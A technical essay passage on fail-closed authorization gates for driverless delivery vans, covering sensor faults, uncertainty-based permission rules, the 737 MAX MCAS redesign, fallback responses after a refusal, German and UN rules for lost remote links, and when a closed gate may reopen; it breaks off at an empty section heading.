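Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses concerned a similar early release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus proceeding before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded its stop arm. The Straits Times reports that the regulator is now examining whether the software update failed, since most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A rule that holds a car until a positive release still depends on the car correctly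 recognizing the signal and when it ends.

Impostors are a separate problem. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The gate can treat signals to stop and signals to go differently. The van should stop for anyone who appears to be directing traffic, because a false stop signal usually causes only a delay. A signal to go deserves more suspicion, since a thief in a reflective jacket could wave a delivery van into an alley.

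When a person signals the van to go, a remote operator can look at the images and, if the person seems to be a genuine officer, send a signed approval for the movement. The approval gives the gate proof of the operator's identity, but the officer's identity still depends on the operator's judgement. This process is slower than a human driver's response, and it fails if the link is down or the operator misreads the scene, as the agent in Austin did. The van's own safety check must still confirm that the path is clear, because an officer can also overlook a motorcycle.

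Police sometimes direct traffic with their vehicles instead of hand signals. In the other recall Rivers describes, a Waymo car tried to overtake officers who were slowing all lanes of a freeway with a rolling roadblock. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked that too. Waymo has responded by keeping its cars off freeways for now, which avoids the problem of recognizing such a roadblock.

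That restriction can conflict with an officer's directions. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the diversion leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. An officer can overrule a red light, but not the limits of what the car's designers have tested. The car should refuse the diversion and call for help, even though it may then block the road the officer is trying to clear.

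## When the vehicle's own state is unknown

A van that has lost its approval, or has received one from a sender it can't verify, can still measure its own speed and position and use them to wait or pull over safely. If the speed reading fails, the gate can't determine whether a command is allowed or whether the fallback is safe. For example, applying the parking brake holds a stationary van in place, but at 50 km/h it can lock the rear wheels and make the van skid.

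One bad reading can also corrupt many others. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes this problem with the vanes on an aircraft's nose that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air. A faulty vane can cause wrong airspeed and altitude readings, which then reach both the pilots and the flight controls. In the van, a wrong speed reading may similarly affect the door locks and the estimates of stopping distance and position.

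### Five ways a reading can fail

| Fault | Example | How to detect it | What can escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The speed sensor sends nothing | A timer runs out | A component that fills the gap with a number |
| Stale | The speed is correct but two seconds old | Compare the time of measurement with the clock | Old data with a new timestamp |
| Frozen | The speed stays at 0 km/h as the van pulls away | Check that the reading changes when it should | A frozen zero while the van stands still |
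| Implausible | The speed falls from 50 km/h to 0 in a tenth of a second | Check the range and the rate of change | A slow drift |
| Contradictory | The wheel sensors show 0 km/h and the satellite receiver 30 | Compare independent sources | Two sources with the same error |

A frozen reading is hard to detect because each message arrives on time with a believable value. A speed reading frozen at zero, for example, is correct while the van is stationary, so the fault only becomes visible when the van should be moving. If the motor has been driving the wheels for half a second with the brakes released and the speed is still zero, either the reading is wrong or the van is stuck. The gate should refuse new manoeuvres in both cases.

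Boeing's new software applies this kind of test to the angle-of-attack vanes in five situations. The vanes should briefly swing to a high value as the aircraft pitches up at take-off, then read near zero once the aircraft is fast enough. A vane hit by a bird can jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. When a vane does not react as expected, the software either blocks its data or replaces it with a default value.

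Tests like these need a record of earlier readings. But Autoware.Auto's failure analysis recommends that the software tracking the vehicle's mode rely on the last observation instead of a history, so that one missed update doesn't leave it in an inconsistent state. A gate can use the history to decide whether to trust a sensor, and the latest trusted reading to decide on the command.

The same analysis recommends clamping out-of-range input data, or replacing them with the nearest permitted value. Clamping suits a steering command whose angle is too large, but it is dangerous for a measurement. If a wiring fault produces a speed of −300 km/h and the lower limit is zero, clamping turns an obviously broken reading into evidence that the van is standing still. For sensor data that might be wrong or corrupted, every component in Autoware.Auto is supposed to validate its inputs instead.

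### How a default value unlocks the doors

Suppose a passenger in a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h asks the voice assistant to unlock the doors. The benchmark in *From Intent to Action* requires confirmation when a passenger says "Unlock all doors", even if the car is parked. At highway speed, the request may call for a refusal.

Suppose the cable to the speed sensor breaks, and the component that assembles the vehicle's status message writes 0 in the speed field. The gate permits unlocking only below 3 km/h. This rule is worded to fail closed, but the 0 passes the check and the doors unlock while the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The log will also show a stationary car, which will mislead anyone who investigates.

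A missing value can become zero without any engineer choosing zero as the default. Some programming languages set new numeric variables to zero, and some message formats turn an absent number into zero when the receiver reads it. A missing gear value can become "park" in the same way.

A different default would create another problem. A default of 130 km/h would keep the doors locked, but would also satisfy a rule that lets the car join a motorway only above 60 km/h. The message therefore needs a separate status field that marks each reading as valid, missing or suspect, and the gate should check the status before using the number. A default like Boeing's can still be useful in a calculation that requires a number, as long as the sensor warning stays attached.

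*From Intent to Action* names vehicle states such as parked, moving at low or highway speed, reversing and stopped at an intersection, but not "unknown". The language models always received a vehicle state, so the results don't show how they would handle a missing speed. Even with a state provided, the three best models chose immediate execution in two or three of the 161 scenarios that called for something else. The study concludes that an independent layer must check the vehicle's state before any function runs. That layer will need a value for "unknown".

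Refusing to unlock can be dangerous too. A crash may break the speed sensor when people in the car need to get out quickly. A mechanical inside handle lets them open the door without weakening the rule for voice commands, much as the bar on a fire exit works without a badge.

### Permit only what every possible state allows

When the exact state is unknown, the gate can still work out a range of states the vehicle could be in. It should permit a command only if the command would be allowed in every one of them:

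Permit(c, t) = 1 only if Allowed(c, s) = 1 for every s in U(t)

U(t), the uncertainty set, contains every state s that is possible at time t given the last trusted readings. When the readings are fresh and accurate, the set is very small and the rule is almost the same as an ordinary check. As readings get older or disappear, the set grows and fewer commands pass.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* gives a version of this rule that also works for limits such as distance and speed. It writes each constraint as a number that is zero or negative when the action satisfies that constraint. The gate finds the largest of these numbers across all constraints and possible states, and authorizes the action only if that number is zero or negative, so it refuses any action that would break a constraint in even one possible state.

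The review applies the same caution to a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. With a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view and it can count on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate should not let it continue. Every other component could miss the danger if the map is outdated. The planner would choose a shortcut through the aisle, a filter for harmful instructions would pass "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller might accept the speed because it relies on the same map.

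These numbers are illustrative, and the review takes the rule from existing work on safe control. A system's reachable set is the set of states it could get to. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) studies such sets for the safety assurance of autonomous vehicles. A gate that checks only speed needs just simple arithmetic.

### A van that was standing still two seconds ago

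The numbers in this example are invented. The last trusted reading showed the van standing still, that reading is now 2 seconds old, and the van can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Its greatest possible speed is:

0 + 3 × 2 = 6 m/s = 21.6 km/h

The van could also have moved 6 metres, so a permission that depends on the van being stopped at the barrier is no longer safe to use. The table applies the rule to unlocking the doors, with a limit of 3 km/h.

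| Age of the reading | Greatest possible speed | Greatest possible distance | Unlock the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.1 km/h | 2 cm | Yes |
| 0.25 s | 2.7 km/h | 9 cm | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 5.4 km/h | 38 cm | No |
| 2 s | 21.6 km/h | 6 m | No |

The rule also produces a freshness bound for each command:

Greatest acceptable age = (speed limit for the command − last trusted speed) ÷ greatest acceleration

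For the doors this is about 0.28 seconds. If the limit were exactly zero, no reading would ever be fresh enough, because the van could have started moving a millisecond after the measurement. Designers therefore have to allow unlocking at some low speed where it does no harm.

The result holds only if the van cannot accelerate faster than the assumed limit. If the motor can achieve at most 3 m/s² on level ground, a 10% downhill slope raises the maximum acceleration to about 4 m/s² and the greatest possible speed after 2 seconds to about 29 km/h. A truck that hits the van from behind could push it past any speed calculated from the van's motor alone.

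The rule may be too pessimistic for a van waiting at a barrier, which is very unlikely to have accelerated as hard as it can. The gate can often rule out that possibility with other evidence. If a separate sensor shows that the parking brake is on, the van is probably still where it was. The gate also records every command it lets through, and if it has passed only commands to hold still, the planner can't have driven the van away. But that record doesn't rule out a runaway motor or brakes that have released, so designers have to decide which of these faults the uncertainty set should include.

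The rule is harder to apply to a van that was moving. Suppose the last trusted speed was 50 km/h, the reading is 2 seconds old and the brakes can slow the van at up to 8 m/s². Its speed could now be anything from 0 to 71.6 km/h. The gate can block commands to unlock the doors or start an overtaking manoeuvre, but the van still has to do something, and there may be no fallback that is acceptable at every speed in that range. Hard braking might be fine at 10 km/h but could cause a rear-end collision at 70 km/h. Designers therefore need to choose in advance the protective action that does the least harm across the range.

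### Two sensors or three

Extra sensors can keep the uncertainty set small, but the benefit depends on how the gate combines their readings. Suppose that each time the gate checks whether the van is stationary, each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving no reading and, if the van is moving, a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly showing that it is stationary. These probabilities are invented, and the table assumes that the sensors fail independently.

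| Rule for accepting "stationary" | Chance of losing the input | Chance of accepting a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 million |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two of three sensors | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 33 million |

Each sensor has a chance p of giving no reading and a chance w of giving a wrong one. If both sensors are required, the chance of losing the input is about 2p, because losing either sensor is enough, and the chance of a wrong reading is w². If either sensor is accepted alone, those chances are p² and about 2w. If two of three sensors are required, they are about 3p² and 3w², because any of the three pairs can fail together.

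Opening a gate when either of two sensors permits it is a poor rule, because each added sensor is another way to get a false permit. Requiring both to agree protects well against wrong readings but doubles the refusals caused by sensors that stop reporting. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree cuts those refusals by a factor of more than 600 and still keeps false permits rare.

The assumption that sensors fail independently is often wrong. When hard braking on ice locks all four wheels, every wheel-speed sensor can show zero while the van is still sliding. The failure of a shared power supply can disable all the sensors at once, and a shared software error can make them wrong in the same way. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures.

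Suppose 1 in 100 wrong readings comes from a cause that affects every sensor. The chance that two sensors are wrong together is then at least 0.01 × 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 1 million, which is 100 times the figure in the table. Two of three gives almost the same result, so the third sensor no longer adds much protection. If the share is 1 in 10, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which is only ten times lower than with one sensor.

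Combining sensors that work in different ways helps more than adding copies of the same one. A satellite receiver or a radar pointed at the road does not depend on whether the wheels are turning, but a receiver loses its signal in a tunnel, and dirt can block a radar.

Sensors that measure a quantity also never agree exactly, so the gate needs a tolerance. If the wheels are 1.7 metres apart and the van turns with a radius of 10 metres, the outer wheels move about 19% faster than the inner ones. A tolerance below 19% would reject healthy sensors in turns that tight, but a much higher one could miss a faulty sensor on a straight road.

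### What the 737 MAX redesign changed

The best-documented case of a machine acting on a single false reading is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the Boeing 737 MAX that moves the horizontal surface of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. It was meant to make the controls feel heavy enough to meet the regulations in manoeuvres that airliners rarely perform. False data from one angle-of-attack sensor could activate it, according to a summary of a review by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator.

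Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators found that a replacement sensor had been miscalibrated in an earlier repair. MCAS, the flight-control software, pushed the nose down repeatedly because it reset each time the pilots corrected it with the trim switch and let go, and it could act again five seconds later. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced a similar fault, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. From this, the FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the problem with existing procedures. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people.

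The aircraft's electronics could not detect a fault like the miscalibration. The FAA distinguishes a "detected failed" sensor, such as one with a broken circuit, from "valid erroneous" data, which come from a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor and carry a label marking them as valid. The redesigned software treats the two cases differently:

- If the electronics detect a failed sensor, MCAS continues with the other one.
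- If both sensors appear valid but differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight.

A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the software cannot safely choose between them. Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft.

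When the two readings are close enough, the software takes the median of those readings and its own previous result. With a previous result of 2 degrees and readings of 1 and 4, it uses 2. This reduces the effect of small oscillations in a faulty signal, but it isn't a vote among three sensors, because the third number is a past result. The previous result is initially set to zero, which is a reasonable default for MCAS because a low angle doesn't activate it, but a default of zero has the opposite effect for the door locks.

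Continuing on one sensor after a detected failure brings back some of the original risk. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because the redesign limits the damage. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can move the tail surface by at most 2.5 degrees. Another limit ensures that the pilots can keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. A vehicle gate can similarly limit damage, for example by capping the speed of any manoeuvre it permits while a backup sensor is out of service.

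Comparing the two sensors would not reveal an error they share, such as one caused by the same faulty calibration equipment. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required a test of the sensors along with the new software. In this test, a fixture holds each vane at a known position while technicians check the reading, so each sensor has to match an outside reference as well as the other sensor.

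Boeing's newer monitors can also identify which vane has failed, because they check each one against its expected behaviour. They work in the air data system and can stop faulty data before it reaches other functions, whereas the 2020 comparison protected MCAS and speed trim. Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records for sensor failures and that the monitors would have caught every failure they found. Its account doesn't give the number of failures or false alarms.

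According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), US law requires an enhanced angle-of-attack system or an equivalent across the 737 MAX fleet, with deadlines that depend on the approval of the 737-10. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the FAA has now approved the aircraft. Newly certificated aircraft must have the system from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, about eleven years after the first crash.

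### Where the comparison with a car ends

MCAS works only while a pilot is flying by hand. If the software switches it off, the pilot still controls the aircraft, although the controls may feel too light in some manoeuvres. A driverless van has no pilot, and it needs its speed measurement to drive. When its sensors disagree, the van can switch off a function such as remote door unlocking, but it cannot switch off braking.

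The harmless response is also easier to identify for MCAS than for the van. In both accidents MCAS acted when it should not have, so doing nothing is usually the better choice when the sensors disagree. A speed reading that is too low could unlock the van's doors or make its stopping distance look shorter than it is, while one that is too high could trigger needless hard braking in traffic.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, the van can stop and wait for someone to inspect it. But a rule like the one for MCAS, which keeps the function off for the rest of the flight, could leave the van blocking a street if the rule disabled all movement.

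## What the vehicle does after a refusal, and when the gate may reopen

A moving van still has to act after a refusal, so designers need to separate the gate's decision from the vehicle's response. The gate permits or refuses each command and records the reason. A second component, the fallback selector, checks the vehicle's situation and which parts still work, then proposes a protective action, which also goes through the gate under the standing rules. This separation helps engineers correct the right component. If the van makes a dangerous stop after a correct refusal, they need to fix how the selector chooses a response, without changing the permission rule.

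### Five possible responses

| Response | What it needs | What makes it unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | Working brakes and evidence that the van is stationary | An unknown speed, or a dangerous place such as a railway crossing |
| Finish the approved path | Position, a clear view ahead, steering, brakes and a stored copy of the path | Loss of position or forward sensing, or an order to stop |
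| Stop in lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in lane | Brake or steering failure |
| Pull over | The same, plus drive power, a view to the side and rear, and a free space | Failed side sensors, a dead motor or no space |
| Hand over to a person | Someone ready to drive and, for a remote driver, a fast link with live video | Nobody in the vehicle and no link |

Responses that leave the vehicle in a safer place tend to need more working parts. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in lane, but a van with a failed side radar could hit a cyclist on the way to the kerb. The selector can go down an ordered list and take the first response whose inputs all pass their checks. The last response on the list, such as braking along the last trusted path, should need as few working parts as possible.

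To finish an approved path, the vehicle needs a stored copy of it, because the fault may have stopped the planner. Finishing the path is more appropriate when the approval expired without any message from the operator than when the operator cancelled it, since the operator may have seen a hazard such as a motorcycle.

A handover takes time, so the vehicle needs another response until the handover is complete. If a person needs five seconds to understand the scene, a vehicle at 110 km/h travels about 153 metres in that time. For a driverless van without a link, handing over will usually mean stopping and then waiting for help.

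### When a stop in lane counts as minimal risk

Germany's remote-driving ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill with hazard lights on, in as safe a place as possible. On the way there, the vehicle must take due account of the traffic and give its occupants and everyone else the greatest possible safety. Either the vehicle or its remote driver can start the manoeuvre.

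"As safe as possible" depends on where the vehicle can still safely go. On a motorway, a vehicle with failed side sensors may be unable to cross safely to the hard shoulder. Its own lane is then the safest place it can reach, so stopping there can meet the definition.

Suppose the vehicle stops just beyond a bend, where other drivers can see it from only 80 metres away. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who takes one second to react has about 49 metres left to brake. Even if the driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s², the car hits the stationary vehicle at about 43 km/h.

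The new UN regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is weaker than "minimal". In *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, when the regulation was still a draft, the engineering body SAE noted that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached this condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic occurred on the way. The draft also did not define an unsafe stopping place. A later proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the regulation's tables.

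A company needs to record where its vehicles stopped and what the traffic around them did, as well as whether they reached the condition. Otherwise, it would count the stop beyond the bend as a success.

### Which response suits which loss

No standard prescribes the choices below. They are based on what each response requires, and they assume that the van drives itself and has lost only the input listed.

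| Lost input | Parked | Slow street | Motorway | On a railway crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Hold still, because waiting does little harm | Stay in lane or wait at the barrier, because ordinary driving needs no fresh approval | Stay in lane and skip the manoeuvre, for the same reason | Move off the rails under the standing rule, which needs no fresh approval |
| Remote link | Hold still, because nobody can help if the trip goes wrong | Finish any pass under way, then pull over, because no operator can call the van back | Drive to the next exit, because stopping in lane is more dangerous than a short drive without help | Move off the rails, then stop and wait for the link |
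| Sender's identity | Hold still and alert security staff | Ignore the command and carry on, because a forged message should not be able to stop the van | Ignore the command and carry on, for the same reason | Move off the rails, because the rule relies on the van's own sensors |
| Speed | Hold still with the parking brake already on | Brake gently to a stop in lane, because a rear-end collision does less harm at low speed | Slow gently and use the hard shoulder, because hard braking in fast traffic is dangerous | Creep off the rails if a second speed source works; otherwise alert the railway |
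| Position | Hold still, because the van cannot plan a route | Pull over using cameras, because finding the kerb needs no map | Follow the lane markings to the hard shoulder, which also needs no map | Use the last trusted position if the wheels have not turned since |

The van can ignore a single message with a bad signature. But if it cannot verify any operator, it has effectively lost its remote link and should respond as it would to any other loss of that link.

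A van that drives on to the next exit without a link is still fail-closed, because it uses only the permission it already holds, as a train does under ETCS. Designers should still set a limit, such as ten minutes or the next exit, whichever comes first, because otherwise the van could complete a day's deliveries without supervision.

The best protection on a railway crossing is to avoid stopping there. The authorization gate could refuse to let the van enter a crossing unless there is room on the far side and the van's speed and position readings are sound. The van would sometimes wait a few seconds longer before the rails, but it would be much less likely to get trapped on them behind a broken-down car.

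If a common cause such as a power failure removes several inputs at once, the selector has to go back to its ordered list and find a response that still works.

### German rules for a lost link

Germany's ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a law firm's summary, describes it as a five-year framework for trying out remote driving on public roads. It covers vehicles that a person steers from outside, at up to 80 km/h. A separate law covers vehicles that drive themselves, including the delivery van, but the ordinance is useful here because it spells out what must happen when the link fails:

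- The vehicle must detect by itself that an essential data link has broken, that a system needed for driving has failed or that it has reached the edge of its approved area.
- After a broken link or a failed system, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own without endangering other road users.
- Remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and fixed the cause.

The fallback automation that stops the vehicle may be simpler than the automation the law requires of a self-driving vehicle. This makes it possible to remotely drive vehicles that cannot drive themselves, but a simple fallback may be worse at finding a good place to stop. The vehicle must also have an emergency braking system that is functionally distinct from the fallback, which should make a single software fault less likely to disable both.

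As with a broken link, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition if someone gains unauthorized access to the radio link or if the remote driver leaves the seat. If the driver is present but inattentive, the system first gives a warning and stops the vehicle only if the driver does not react.

The ordinance also has a graded response to delay. It adds the time for video to reach the driver's screen to the time for a command to reach the vehicle's actuators. If this total delay, L, exceeds 0.2 seconds, the remote driver must slow to a speed at which the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it did before:

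Adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ L

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h. If the delay persists at that speed, the system recalculates the limit from there. Read literally, the rule then lowers the limit to 32 km/h and then to about 26 km/h, even if the delay gets no worse. A lasting delay would therefore bring the vehicle close to a standstill, although 40 km/h seems slow enough from the formula alone.

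Bundesgesetzblatt also requires tests in the area where the vehicle will operate. The local authority must check whether places with poor radio coverage, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, are suitable. It must also check the fallback under real conditions in this area, since a stop that works on a test track may leave the vehicle in a tunnel.

When the link breaks or a fallback begins, the vehicle must store data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after it. The data include position, speed, delay and commands received. The vehicle's keeper must send them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay. These records would let investigators compare when the link failed with when the vehicle responded.

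### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) calls it draft Regulation No. 185 in a formal notice dated 30 July, which starts a six-month period for objections. The countries that have signed the underlying agreement will be deemed to have adopted it unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

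The UN regulation leaves more of the reasoning to the manufacturer than the German ordinance does. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and monitor vehicles after deployment. A manufacturer whose vehicles depend on remote help would have to address loss of the remote link in its safety argument. This allows different responses on a motorway and a slow street, but the quality of each response depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence and on the authority that examines it.

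### A delivery van with an onboard monitor

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a system for parcel delivery that reduces a vehicle's autonomy in steps. An onboard monitor, which they call a dependability cage, checks the driving system while the vehicle is moving. A person in a remote command centre sees the live sensor data and can choose among these modes:

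- In full autonomous driving, the vehicle drives without help.
- In limited autonomous driving, the vehicle drives with a smaller required safety distance while the operator watches.
- In remote manual driving, the operator has full control.
- In an emergency stop, the vehicle stands still until a person intervenes.

The monitor uses speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that must be free of obstacles. If the laser scanner returns more than a set number of points from inside that zone, the monitor treats them as an obstacle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which falls when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. A failed check triggers an emergency stop and a message to the command centre.

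The monitor can reduce the vehicle's autonomy by itself, but the operator must confirm that the problem is over before full autonomy returns. This is a form of slow reopening in which the delay comes from human judgement rather than a timer.

The researchers first tested the system in a laboratory with a model car at one-eighth scale. The car followed a delivery route with several obstructions:

- An object partly blocked the road. The vehicle stopped, and the operator switched it to limited autonomous driving so that it could squeeze past.
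- A person was playing with a ball in the road. The operator waited until the person had left, then restored full autonomy.
- Leaves covered the camera. The operator asked the postman to clear the lens and checked the image before restoring full autonomy.

The researchers ran the field tests with a full-size electric vehicle on a track in Brunswick, Germany. Sunlight and the larger number of scanners produced false laser points, so they filtered the data and adjusted the safety zone. They then drove towards a stationary object at speeds from 5 to 20 metres per second. In another test, they covered the camera with a translucent bag. The monitor detected both problems.

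The description of the obstacle test is unclear on an important point. The system reportedly requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact, but even with hard braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and 25 metres from 20 metres per second. The wording may mean that the vehicle came to rest 1 metre from the object, but Aniculaesei and colleagues report no stopping distances that would confirm this. They also don't report the number of runs or the rate of false alarms, so the tests show that the handovers can work but not how reliably.

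The researchers also designed the mode changes for model checking, in which software checks every state a system can reach for rule violations. Their safety guarantee assumes negligible delay between the vehicle and the command centre, and between the sensors and the driving software. This excludes a lost link, and none of the scenarios they describe includes one. If the link failed after an emergency stop, the operator could not restore autonomy, and the vehicle would have to wait for someone to reach it.

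Limited autonomous driving creates another problem for a gate, because the operator gets the vehicle past an obstacle by reducing the required safety distance. If the link fails during the pass, there may be no one who can restore the normal distance. Designers could make the reduced distance expire at the end of the narrow section, whether or not the operator's confirmation has arrived.

### Why reopening should be slower than closing

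Suppose the van loses its link and the gate closes. A heartbeat arriving two seconds later shows that the link works now, but a link that has just failed is more likely to fail again than one that has worked all day.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli argues that autonomous weapons should lose permission at once and regain it deliberately. He describes a weapon that restricts its permitted actions under jamming, then restores them all when one reading briefly improves. He calls repeated switching like this "permission flapping". Engineers prevent similar switching in other machines with hysteresis, using different thresholds for turning something on and off. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20°C.

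Oktenli also wants each recovered permission tied to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission lapses if the target track or software version changes before the weapon acts. His article is an opinion piece with no experiments, and it concerns weapons, for which doing nothing is often the safer choice. A vehicle can use the same asymmetry for starting a manoeuvre, but it still needs a way to finish one already under way, and it doesn't have to brake as soon as the gate closes.

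For the van, reopening should meet three conditions:

- **The evidence persists.** Every failed input has to stay valid for a set time, and one good message is not enough.
- **Someone or something decides again.** The planner makes a new plan from current sensor data, and the operator approves it if it needs approval.
- **Old commands stay out.** The gate discards movement commands and approvals that waited in a queue while it was closed.

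Queues are easy to overlook because several components can create them. At about 33 commands per second, a two-second interruption could leave some 66 steering and speed commands waiting. If a component released them in order, the van would steer for the road as it was two seconds earlier. Autoware avoids part of this problem because its control interface doesn't store a series of past commands. But the specification also calls for "reliable" delivery, meaning the messaging software resends lost messages, so the gate still needs to check each command's age.

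If the operator approved the pass and then cancelled it during an outage, both messages may arrive when the link returns. The gate should discard the approval, apply the cancellation and confirm the cancellation to the operator. It should not delete the whole queue, because that would delete the cancellation too.

### A link that flickers every few seconds

In this invented example, the van is waiting at the barrier. Its link works for four seconds, drops for two and repeats this pattern for a minute before becoming stable. The van sends a request at second 0. The operator approves it at second 5, during the first outage, and the approval arrives at second 6. The pass takes seven seconds.

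One gate reopens with the first heartbeat. The other reopens only after ten seconds of unbroken heartbeats, followed by a new approval that takes the operator five seconds.

| | Gate that reopens at once | Gate that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Closings caused by the link | 10 | 1 |
| Start of the pass | Second 6 | About second 75 |
| Approval used | The one that waited in the queue | A new one, based on current images |
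| Link during the pass | Drops at second 10 | Has worked for 15 seconds at the start |

With the first gate, the van is in the oncoming lane when the link drops. If the operator sees a motorcycle at second 10.5 and cancels immediately, the message arrives at second 12, after the van has driven another 6 metres. Any seven-second pass that starts during the minute will include an outage, because the link never works for more than four seconds at a time. A waiting period at least as long as the manoeuvre would have revealed this pattern.

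The second gate makes the van wait 69 seconds longer. At a barrier, that is a small price.

The difference is greater for a remotely driven car in traffic. Suppose it travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² after one second without a link. If the gate reopens as soon as the link returns, the car slows to about 36 km/h, speeds up again and repeats this every six seconds. The driver behind sees it brake ten times in a minute for no apparent reason. If the gate stays closed until the link is stable, the car makes one controlled stop but may block the street while it waits.

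### How long the gate should wait

A simple model shows how the waiting period behaves on good and bad links. Suppose brief interruptions occur at random, on average once every m seconds, and the gate needs W seconds without one. The average time before it reopens is:

Average wait = m × (e^(W ÷ m) − 1)

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718.

| Required clean period | Interruption every 5 s | Every minute | Every 10 minutes |
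|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 10 s | 32 s | 11 s | 10 s |
| 30 s | 34 minutes | 39 s | 31 s |

A ten-second rule adds almost nothing to the wait on a link that fails every ten minutes, but it keeps the gate closed for about half a minute on one that fails every five seconds. The gate therefore stays closed longer on a bad link without any change to its settings. Increasing the period to 30 seconds would make the bad link almost unusable. Designers should set the period from recordings of the actual route, since real interruptions often come in clusters.

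An attacker can exploit the delay before the gate reopens. With a ten-second rule, a half-second burst of jamming every nine seconds keeps the gate closed indefinitely, although the jammer transmits less than 6% of the time. Shortening the wait would be more dangerous, because the attacker could then time the bursts to control when the van can start a manoeuvre.

Oktenli answers a similar objection by proposing that a weapon keep useful functions that don't depend on the lost evidence, such as navigating or returning to a set area. Similarly, a jammed van could still be allowed to turn round in the side street off its own lane or drive back to the depot by a route that needs no approval. If the gate closes several times within a few minutes, the van should stop attempting the pass and alert staff through another channel, if it has one.

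### Reopening after other kinds of loss

A timer works for a flickering link, but time alone does not repair a stolen key or a broken sensor.

| Reason for closing | Evidence needed before reopening | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Unbroken heartbeats and recent messages | The gate for ordinary driving, and an operator for a manoeuvre that needs approval |
| Cancelled approval | A new approval for the current plan | An operator |
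| Suspected stolen key | A replacement key and confirmation that the old one no longer works | Security staff |
| Covered camera | A sharp image that matches the other sensors | An operator, after someone has cleaned the lens |
| Disagreeing speed sensors | Agreement at several speeds and a known cause | A technician |

The German requirement to identify and fix the cause fits the last three cases well. It is harder to apply to a link that returns by itself, because a passing truck or an overloaded radio mast may leave no clear trace. A strict reading could keep a working vehicle at the roadside while staff search for a fault that has gone. But if the signal's return counted as a fix, the gate would open and close every time the link returned and dropped. For short outages, a reasonable compromise would be to require a sustained period without signal loss and a record of where the signal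 failed, but the ordinance sets no such period.

Waiting cannot reveal a speed sensor frozen at zero, because the fault shows only when the van moves, and the closed gate prevents that. A technician could drive the van manually, or the designers could authorize a short test movement in advance. That movement might cover 2 metres at walking pace, with a clear path, an operator watching and a second sensor measuring the distance. If the repaired sensor doesn't register the movement, the gate stays closed.

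## When many vehicles lose permission at once

The fallbacks described so far assume that one vehicle has lost its permission while the traffic around it keeps moving. A single van waiting at a barrier blocks one lane, and other drivers go round it. But if hundreds of vehicles stop in the same few minutes, they fill the spaces they would need for pulling over and hold up the people sent to move them.

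### Why losses coincide

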